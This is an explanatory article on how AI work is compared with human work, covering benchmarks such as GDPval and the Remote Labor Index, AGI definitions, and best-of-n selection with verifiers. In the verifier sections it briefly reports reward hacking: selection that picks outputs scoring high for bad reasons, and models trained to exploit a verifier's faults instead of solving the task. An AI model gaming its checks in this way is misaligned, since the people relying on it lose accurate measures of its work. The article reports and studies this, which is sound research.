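# Whether AI Can Match the Quality of Human Work, and What Predictions of a Singularity Assume

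## How AI and human work are compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that only people used to do, such as writing text, computer code and business reports, and making pictures. Researchers have developed many ways to compare the quality of the results with that of human work. A common view is that people still do some work better, but that a "technological singularity", roughly a runaway acceleration of AI progress, will end their lead by some date.

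Most of these systems run on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat interface to such a model, in November 2022, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini followed. Models read and write in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.

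An AI agent is a language model with tools and a task. It takes a step, such as running code or opening a file, reads the result and picks the next step, and repeats this until it submits finished work. Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold. The scaffold's details can change the results a good deal, according to Brand and Burnham's review for the research group Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

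A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule. Developers use benchmarks mostly to compare AI systems with each other, so scores can rise for years without showing how those systems compare with people.

### Amount, speed, cost and quality

AI output has an amount, a speed, a cost and a quality, and an advantage in one of these says little about the others.

People who say that AI has already overtaken us usually mean in the amount it produces, and the claim is truer by some counts than by others. Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who estimated in February 2024 that his company generated about 100 billion words a day and everyone on earth about 100 trillion, a thousand times as many. By March 2026, China alone was consuming around 140 trillion tokens a day, according to TechRadar's *'Today, the token economy is emerging'*.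 That is about 105 trillion words, close to Altman's estimate for all of humanity. But consumption includes text that models read as well as text they write, and much of what they write is never seen by a person.

AI's share is smaller when only published text is counted. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026 for the Pew Research Center. One page in ten showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. The same program flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which gives some idea of its false-alarm rate. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at new articles and found that 49.9% were mainly AI-generated in the first quarter of 2026. That share has been around half since early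 2025 (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). So AI plausibly exceeds people in tokens generated, roughly equals them in new web articles, and is well behind on the web as a whole.

Speed and cost look even more lopsided until somebody has to check the work. The best worked figures come from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of office tasks from 44 occupations. The average task in the part of it that experts graded took a professional 404 minutes and, at median wages, cost $361. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, turned out a deliverable 90 times faster and 474 times more cheaply. But a professional who uses the model must read what it produced, which took 109 minutes on average, and must do the job from scratch if the result falls short. The expected time is then

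model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time,

where w is the share of tasks on which expert graders preferred the model's work. For GPT-5 w was 39%, which gives about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The 90-fold advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.12, and the 474-fold saving in cost to 1.18. With the older GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred only 12.5% of the time, the professional would have finished sooner without any help. Newer models win more often and save more. Still, on these figures even a model whose work never needed redoing would make the professional only about 3.6 times faster, because the 109 minutes of checking remain.

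Developers can also change a model's speed and price without changing its quality. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times the normal speed for double the price, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In other cases, speed and quality improve together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. OpenAI sensibly reports the score and the time separately.

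Quality means how well a piece of work serves its purpose, as a specified judge rates it against a specified standard. It does not include the amount of work, how fast it was produced or what it cost.

### The argument about a temporary human lead

With amount and quality apart, the common view becomes an argument with four premises:

1. AI exceeds people in the amount of output.
2. People keep a lead in quality in some kinds of work.
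3. A singularity will come by some date.
4. The singularity will raise the quality of AI work to the human level or beyond in every kind of work.

Therefore the human lead in quality will end by that date.

The conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4 without premise 1, which only makes the human lead look like a last holdout. Each of the three needs its own evidence. Comparing actual outputs can settle whether people lead in some kind of work today. Whether and when a singularity will come is a forecast, and the answer depends on which meaning of the word the forecaster uses. Premise 4 is a claim about consequences. A person could accept a date for the singularity, even a near one, and still doubt that its effects will extend to nursing, comedy or the choice of what to build.

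The conclusion could also come true without a singularity. AI might catch up with humans in a given kind of work through ordinary improvement, and in some kinds it may already have done so. In those cases, the date in premise 3 is irrelevant.

### What it takes to match human quality

An AI matches human quality in a kind of work if its outputs do at least as well as those of a stated human baseline, according to a stated judge, on a stated statistic. The claim "AI is now as good as a human" is incomplete because it specifies none of these three. Changing any one of them can change the answer from yes to no, even if the AI's outputs stay the same.

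The **human baseline** is the human work that AI output is compared with. It might come from an average worker, an experienced professional or the best person in the field, and published tests have used very different baselines. Patwardhan and colleagues hired professionals with at least four years of experience in their occupation and an average of 14. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would use a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, uses a much stronger baseline. At least two researchers with direct experience attempt each task after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field, and the best attempt becomes the baseline.

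Using the researchers' best attempt as the baseline can make an AI look weaker than it is. Suppose an AI is exactly as good as those researchers, so that its result and each of theirs are random draws from the same distribution. With two researchers, the AI's result will be the best of the three only a third of the time. A reader who saw "beats the expert baseline on 33% of tasks" would probably conclude that the AI was much worse than the researchers.

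A weak baseline, by contrast, makes a system look better than it is. A system that drafts contracts better than nine in ten adults could still be worse than every practising lawyer, since lawyers are much less than a tenth of the population. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing systems only with people who have the relevant skill. For example, it would rank a system's English writing against that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

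Many AI benchmarks are published without a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit for the people tested. Under the checklist in *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to sound benchmarks, a benchmark earns full marks for its human baseline when its makers report human performance and explain how they measured it, including whether the people were average or expert.

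In GDPval, experts from the relevant occupation rank deliverables without being told which came from a model. Each comparison took them over an hour on average, yet two experts agreed only 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the new ratings put the model's version ahead, so a sizeable share of the losses depended on who was grading. The blinding was also slightly imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

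A client may care about different things than a fellow professional would. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, asks evaluators to judge, as a reasonable client would, whether the AI's deliverable is at least as good as the freelancer's. Brand and Burnham point out that outsiders know little about how such comparisons work in practice, including whether graders think like a customer with money at stake or react to surface polish. That difference could decide whether an attractive slide deck with a wrong total wins the comparison.

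Comparisons can also use the judgment of the general public, as they do for stories and pictures, or the work's later results. An article may satisfy its editor and then find no readers. Graphite suggests that AI-generated articles levelled off because publishers found that they do poorly in search results. That is a hypothesis, but it illustrates a kind of evidence that no panel of graders can replace. For a research plan or an investment, the later outcome is the most important evidence, and it may take years to arrive.

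Comparisons of AI and human work commonly use four statistics: the average rating, the win-or-tie rate, the share of outputs that are acceptable, and the rate of serious failure. The win-or-tie rate is the share of blind comparisons in which judges rate the AI's work as good as the human's or better. Brand and Burnham report that one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won 50% of its GDPval comparisons and tied another 21%, so a headline could give its score as 50% or 71%. When some comparisons are ties, parity on the win-or-tie rate is above 50%. If two equally good workers tie 21% of the time, each wins half of the remaining 79%, so each has a win-or-tie rate of 60.5%. With that many ties, an AI with a win-or-tie rate of 50% wins 29% of its comparisons and loses 50%.

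Changing the standard from "better" to "good enough" affects the result more. Only about 29% of experts' ratings of GPT-5's losing deliverables called the work bad or catastrophic. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Since GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of its comparisons, roughly one in six of its deliverables was unfit for use. Experts preferred the model's work 39% of the time, but more than four in five of the same deliverables were usable.

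An average score can overstate AI's usefulness to an employer who requires work to meet a minimum standard. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models in October 2026 met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including two newer leaders, met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. If a chart meets only two-thirds of the criteria, somebody may have to make it again before the organisation can publish it.

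### When a rare failure decides the matter

The rate of serious failure deserves an example with numbers, which are invented. Suppose an AI and a professional come out level in blind comparisons, so that judges prefer each one's work half the time. A good deliverable is worth $500 to the client. Now and then a deliverable goes badly wrong, perhaps through a misplaced decimal in a bid or a missed clause in a lease, and costs the client $20,000. This happens with 3% of the AI's outputs and 0.5% of the professional's. The expected net value of one deliverable, before paying for it, is

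- for the AI: $500 − 0.03 × $20,000 = −$100;
- for the professional: $500 − 0.005 × $20,000 = $400.

The client would lose money on the AI even if it were free. At these stakes the work is worth having only if fewer than 2.5% of outputs fail badly, since 2.5% of $20,000 is the $500 that a deliverable is worth. If a failure costs $2,000 instead, the values become $440 for the AI and $490 for the professional, and the AI is the better buy if it costs over $50 less. The failure rates are the same in both versions, but the cost of a failure depends on the kind of work, which is one reason why AI can be ready for first drafts of marketing copy but not for drug doses.

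Blind comparisons hardly reflect how serious a failure is. A disastrous deliverable counts as one loss, the same as a sound one that loses because of an ugly chart. On 220 tasks, the size of GDPval's expert-graded set, the AI in the example would produce six or seven bad failures and the professional about one. Those few cases would barely change the win rate, although they determine whether anyone should buy the work.

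There is little data on catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing deliverables were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a false diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is no more than about 2% of everything the model submitted. Patwardhan and colleagues rated only the model's losing work this way, so there is no matching rate for the professionals, who presumably make serious mistakes too. They acknowledge that their estimates of time and money saved leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

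### What "general" adds

So far the comparison has concerned one kind of work at a time. Premise 4 is about every kind, and a high average does not establish that. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that Fable 5.1 still led by 167 to 164 on software engineering, one of the most valuable kinds of work. Generality means parity across kinds of work, so an AI that falls short at some kinds is not general, however strong it is at others.

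Researchers usually discuss generality under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work at human level. Published definitions make this loose description more precise, but in incompatible ways.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI used the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues grant that one can at least try to measure economic value, but they object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. They also note that a system produces economic value only when somebody uses it, and law or custom may prevent that even where the system could do the job.

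*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and deliberately leaves out economic criteria. Drawing on the tests psychologists use on people, Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and long-term memory. Each is worth up to 10%, so 100% means AGI. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues caution against relying on the total alone, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would suffer from "amnesia". They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

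Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by performance and generality rather than by a single threshold. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the higher levels as requiring performance at the 90th percentile, then the 99th, and finally beyond all humans.

| Definition | Quality required | Breadth required | Role of economic value |
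|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Better than people | Most economically valuable work | It is the yardstick |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | That of a well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | None |
| Morris and colleagues | A percentile of skilled adults, higher at each level | Most non-physical tasks | None |

Because definitions of AGI differ so much, people can disagree about whether the same systems qualify. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that AGI was here, Latent Space reported. In November the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are very uneven. The principles OpenAI published in 2026 focus less on a future AGI than its charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

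*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) calls several AGI definitions inconsistent on the ground that human cognition is specialised too. That may be a serious objection for a theory of intelligence, but when comparing work it mainly shows that the human side consists of specialists. No single person can do every kind of work well, and no employer needs one who can, since a company can hire an engineer to design a bridge and a lawyer to handle a lawsuit. The lead in premise 2 therefore belongs to people taken together, each at their own trade. An AI could equal any one well-educated adult at every kind of work and still trail a specialist in each field.

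Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that their AGI would not have to match that combined knowledge and skill. An AI could also meet OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work", or the standard of "most cognitive tasks", while people were still better at the rest. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades the breadth of AI agents, with level 4 agents able to handle the majority of human cognitive domains and level 5 agents able to handle all of them. Premise 4 requires at least level 5, and more if physical work is counted. The closest published term is "Replacement AI", which Hendrycks and colleagues list separately from AGI, but even that would do only "almost all" tasks better and more cheaply than people.

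## When many attempts can make up for lower quality

Producing more work can sometimes lead to better work. A model that usually writes mediocre slogans can write a thousand while a copywriter works on one, and somebody can then show the client only the best. The quality the client sees depends on how good the best slogan is and whether the person or program choosing can find it.

A verifier is anything that distinguishes good output from bad, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a human expert or another model. The usual procedure is best-of-n selection, which generates n candidates, scores each with a verifier, and submits the highest-scoring one.

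### The chance that some attempt succeeds

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts contain at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 1% and k = 300, this probability is 95%, so a model that fails 99 times in 100 will very likely produce at least one correct answer in 300 attempts.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Large Language Monkeys* as coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open Chinese model, up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects. Coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Many attempts could also be cheaper than one attempt by a stronger model. Five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved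 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The projects' own tests identified the working solutions, so nobody had to read the failed ones.

The formula is too optimistic because real problems differ in difficulty. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting a model's average success rate into the formula gives an upper bound on coverage. For example, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions, 27% of the time on average, which would imply 96% coverage after ten attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. When p is zero, more attempts don't help at all. Brown and colleagues ran the Pythia family of small models on a set of programming-contest problems,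 with 10,000 attempts per problem, and none succeeded.

### Finding the right answer in the pile

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, which sounds strict. With p = 1%, 300 attempts produce about 3 correct answers and 297 wrong ones, and about 15 of the wrong ones pass. Only 3 of the 18 accepted answers, or 17%, are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong,

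(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f),

where f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If p is 50% instead of 1%, the same verifier's accepted answers are 95% correct. So a weak model, which has the most to gain from extra attempts, also needs the best verifier. For nine in ten accepted answers to be right at p = 1%, the verifier could let through only about one wrong answer in 900.

Extra attempts do not raise the 17%. Iyengar derives the chance of success for a system that submits one accepted answer at random. In this example, that chance is 7.7% after 10 attempts and 16% after 50, and it never exceeds 17%. But coverage rises to 39% after 50 attempts and 95% after 300.

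This gap appeared in the 2024 experiments when there were no automatic tests. On MATH, Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000 per problem, and coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then chose a final answer without knowing the solution, either by majority vote or with a reward model, a model trained to score outputs. With these methods, accuracy improved at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. As Bay and Yearick explain, a majority vote settles on the model's most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, more votes make the mistake more certain.

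Automatic tests can miss errors too. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, and tested them more thoroughly. Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

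Iyengar reports that the HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This looks like the opposite of the previous finding, but both can be true because the previous finding is a share of accepted programs and Iyengar's is a share of wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its errors pass, while a weak one is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its errors pass. Then about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, against 12% of the weak model's. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. A checker's error rate measured on last year's model may therefore be far too low for this year's, and an automated judge of freelance projects has already overrated new models.

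Choosing among several attempts still improves results with recent models, but by much less than a perfect choice would. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 attempt each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line work, five times. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the attempts in pairs. An ordinary AI judge, which gives a single whole-number score, rated 27% of pairs as ties. Kwok and colleagues removed the ties by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. The success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect choice among the same attempts would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt each from three different models, the corresponding figures were 76.1%, 78.2% and 84.4%. The verifier therefore captured about 38% of the available gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench.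 Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model, and a stronger one might have captured more.

### Better and worse instead of right and wrong

People usually judge a slogan or a report by how good it is, so the calculation is different. If the quality of a model's attempts follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives exact values and several approximations. Returns diminish quickly, so going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds less than going from 10 to 100.

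Those figures apply to a perfect judge. If the judge's scores correlate with true quality at ρ, and both are normally distributed, a candidate that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected true quality ρz standard deviations above average. Picking the top scorer yields ρ times the gain from a perfect judge. Plant breeders rely on the same rule. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* gives the gain as selection intensity times accuracy times standard deviation, where accuracy is the correlation between estimated and true breeding value.

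| Attempts | Perfect judge | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

*Expected gain in true quality, in standard deviations above the model's average attempt*

If a professional's typical work is two standard deviations better than the model's, the model would need about 28 attempts to match it with a perfect judge choosing the best one. With a judge whose scores correlate with true quality at ρ = 0.5, it would need about 20,000. Improving the judge is nearly always a better use of resources than making more attempts.

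Even this overstates what a poor judge can achieve, because under the ρ rule extra attempts never do any harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows formally that if the judge's errors are just normally distributed noise, true quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. In its experiments, however, true quality eventually fell, so the errors must have been of some other kind.

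This probably happens because a reward model is most reliable on the sort of answer it saw in training. A larger pool contains more strange answers, and a few of them get high scores for bad reasons. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality under best-of-n selection either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. Typically, it rises and then falls.

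Accuracy can fall steeply as the number of candidates grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small Llama model answered school mathematics questions and a reward model picked from its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning puzzles, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the scores of answers that were unusual for the reward model. This nearly stopped the decline in mathematics, where accuracy with 512 candidates was 81.1%, but accuracy on the puzzles still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models that control robots. Choosing among several high-scoring candidates, instead of always taking the top one, helped modestly.

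### Building the gain into the model

Developers can also select among attempts during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes a batch of attempts at each practice problem and a program checks the final answers. The training algorithm then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. After many rounds, the model often solves problems on its first try that it used to solve only occasionally. The user then needs no verifier and pays for only one attempt.

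It is less clear whether such training lets a model solve anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared trained models with the ones they started from on several mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better when each model had a few attempts, but the starting models matched and then surpassed them when each had tens or hundreds. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a reason by proving that once a model's strategies specialise in different problems, any update that raises the average first-try success rate must lower the success rate on at least one problem.

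Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divided the gains of 20 released models into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Reward can raise the success rate on a problem only after the model has solved it at least once by chance, so training, like repeated sampling, cannot help when the chance of success is zero (p = 0).

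*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clear exception, a model trained to write formal specifications of what programs should do. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, and failed on only one that the starting model did solve. Yang's models had at most 32 billion parameters and the one in *AuXSpec* had 27 billion, so neither result settles the question for the largest systems. The dispute matters less when comparing AI with human work, because a client normally receives one deliverable, and a model that is right more often on the first attempt does better work by ordinary standards.

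A verifier's faults can also affect training. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained on the verifier's feedback may learn to exploit those faults instead of solving the task.

### Shared flaws and single chances

Repeated attempts help most when they fail for different reasons. Attempts by one model often fail for the same reason, and switching models helps less than expected. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems correlated at 0.80. All 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified had failed on the same 26 of its 500 issues.

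Judges also often make the same mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. On average they accepted about 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Using the majority of nine judgments instead of a single judgment therefore changed the final success rate by no more than 0.3 points. It raised the rate by as much as 4.8 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which the judges' errors overlapped less.

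The worst case is when the attempts and the checks share a flaw. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied coding tasks that contain a false premise. A model that treats the premise as true writes both programs and tests that depend on it, so the wrong programs pass. Using more of these tests to choose among the programs barely helped.

Some work, such as performing surgery, negotiating a deal or announcing a merger, allows only one attempt. A speechwriter can choose among fifty drafts, but the speaker addresses the audience once. A judge can still compare candidate plans beforehand, on paper or in simulation, but must predict how each would turn out, and for many such decisions ρ is probably low.

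With a single candidate, a verifier can only approve or veto. Iyengar shows that requiring a verifier's approval cut the share of issues a software agent solved on one try from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier also rejected correct solutions and the agent had no second attempt. A veto is still useful where a bad result is much worse than none, as with a drug dose.

### Who checks the output

When no automatic verifier is good enough, people have to check the answers, and their time does not get cheaper when the model does. In the 17% example, a person would have to review about six accepted answers to find a correct one. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per review, that would take almost 11 hours, longer than a professional needed to do the average task from scratch.

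The best-measured case comes from mathematics. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier, also a language model, narrowed its answers to 212, and mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of those. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but 50 of the 63 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. The other 13, about one in 15 of the answers graded, correctly answered the question he meant.

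The longest step was then finding out whether the solutions were already in the literature, and eight of the 13 were not new. The project's experts judged that none of the remaining five would have made a research paper by itself. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that the AI merely located and some of the 700 problems were not really open. The figures are still a sound measure of how much people had to read for each useful result. Feng and colleagues add that claims about AI speeding up science tend to include the successes but leave out the hours spent on failures.

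Machine-checked proofs can replace part of this work, but they cannot show whether the formal statement matches the intended question or whether the answer is new. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another test in which people graded all the proofs by hand. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, for a total of 78 to 117 reviews.

DeepMind's team decided how many answers to generate and check, but journal editors and volunteer software maintainers can't control how many submissions they receive. Someone who can produce a plausible paper or bug report for a dollar may gain from sending it even if it has only a 17% chance of being right, because someone else has to spend hours checking it. Similarly, when an employee forwards a long AI-written report without reading it, the employee's output goes up, but a colleague has to sort the good parts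 from the bad.

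## How AI does on paid professional projects

The best evidence about paid work comes from two benchmarks with very different results. On GDPval's office tasks, experts rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at least as good as a professional's in 71% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, the same model did that well only 2.5% of the time, according to Scale AI's official leaderboard. GPT-5.2 ran with more reasoning effort on GDPval, but that hardly explains a gap this large.

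### Office tasks

For OpenAI's GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. They picked 44 occupations from these sectors with high total wages and mainly digital tasks. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, and each task went through five human reviews on average. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the human grades cover those. One task, quoted in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, has the model act as a police department's firearms training coordinator and write a report to the chief about buying new duty rifles.

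Each model attempted every public task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the professional's deliverable, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. In September 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Brand and Burnham report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. AI had overtaken experienced professionals by early 2026 on office tasks that come with full instructions.

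About 5% of the tasks have become easier with time because they assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a newer model can look up what happened. This may have helped GPT-5.2 Pro a little, but not enough to account for its lead.

Humans assigned all of these grades. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro picks the better of two models' deliverables. It includes no human deliverables, so it can show that one model is better than another but not how either compares with a person.

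Results also varied widely between kinds of office work. In the 2025 tests, the strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but in some other sectors every model did poorly. Transformer notes that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 usually beat the professionals at software development.

Results also varied by file format. Claude had the highest win rates for PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, where appearance counts, and GPT-5 had the highest for plain text. GPT-5 was more accurate than Claude but often lost because of its formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote a longer prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them, which it had previously done only 15% of the time. With the new prompt it did so 97% of the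 time. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. So some of the professionals' lead in 2025 came from the model's failure to check its files, which a longer prompt could partly correct.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already finished. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers samples of past work. Each project has a brief, any input files the job needs, and the professional's deliverable. Typical jobs are animations, 3D models, floor plans, graphic designs and sound editing. Together the projects cost $143,991 and took over 6,000 hours, though the median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours.

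Three human evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. They pass the AI's deliverable if they think a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the professional's. They overlook minor flaws in the AI's work if the professional's has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's deliverable passes.

Evaluators in the 2025 tests could easily agree with each other because almost every deliverable failed. They agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPVal, but two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would also agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work improved.

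The best automation rate has risen quickly since then.

| Model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

*Highest automation rate at each date; the counts follow from the rates*

The July figure comes from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs the index with the data company Scale AI. Other accounts from that month, such as Import AI (2026), give 16.1% for Fable 5. The figures differ because US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Fable 5 had passed 35 of those projects, and the later figure implies that it passed three of the remaining 22.

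The November figure comes from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model, which also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic does not name the judges there. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a single project, which is not a meaningful difference. The increase from 43 projects for Fable 5.1 to 99 for Fable 5.2 is far too large to be luck.

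Better visual skills may partly explain that jump. Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on a test of reading charts, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1. The score on AA-Briefcase, another benchmark of knowledge work, rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. Anthropic also describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing 3D objects and making animations and videos, and the index contains many such projects.

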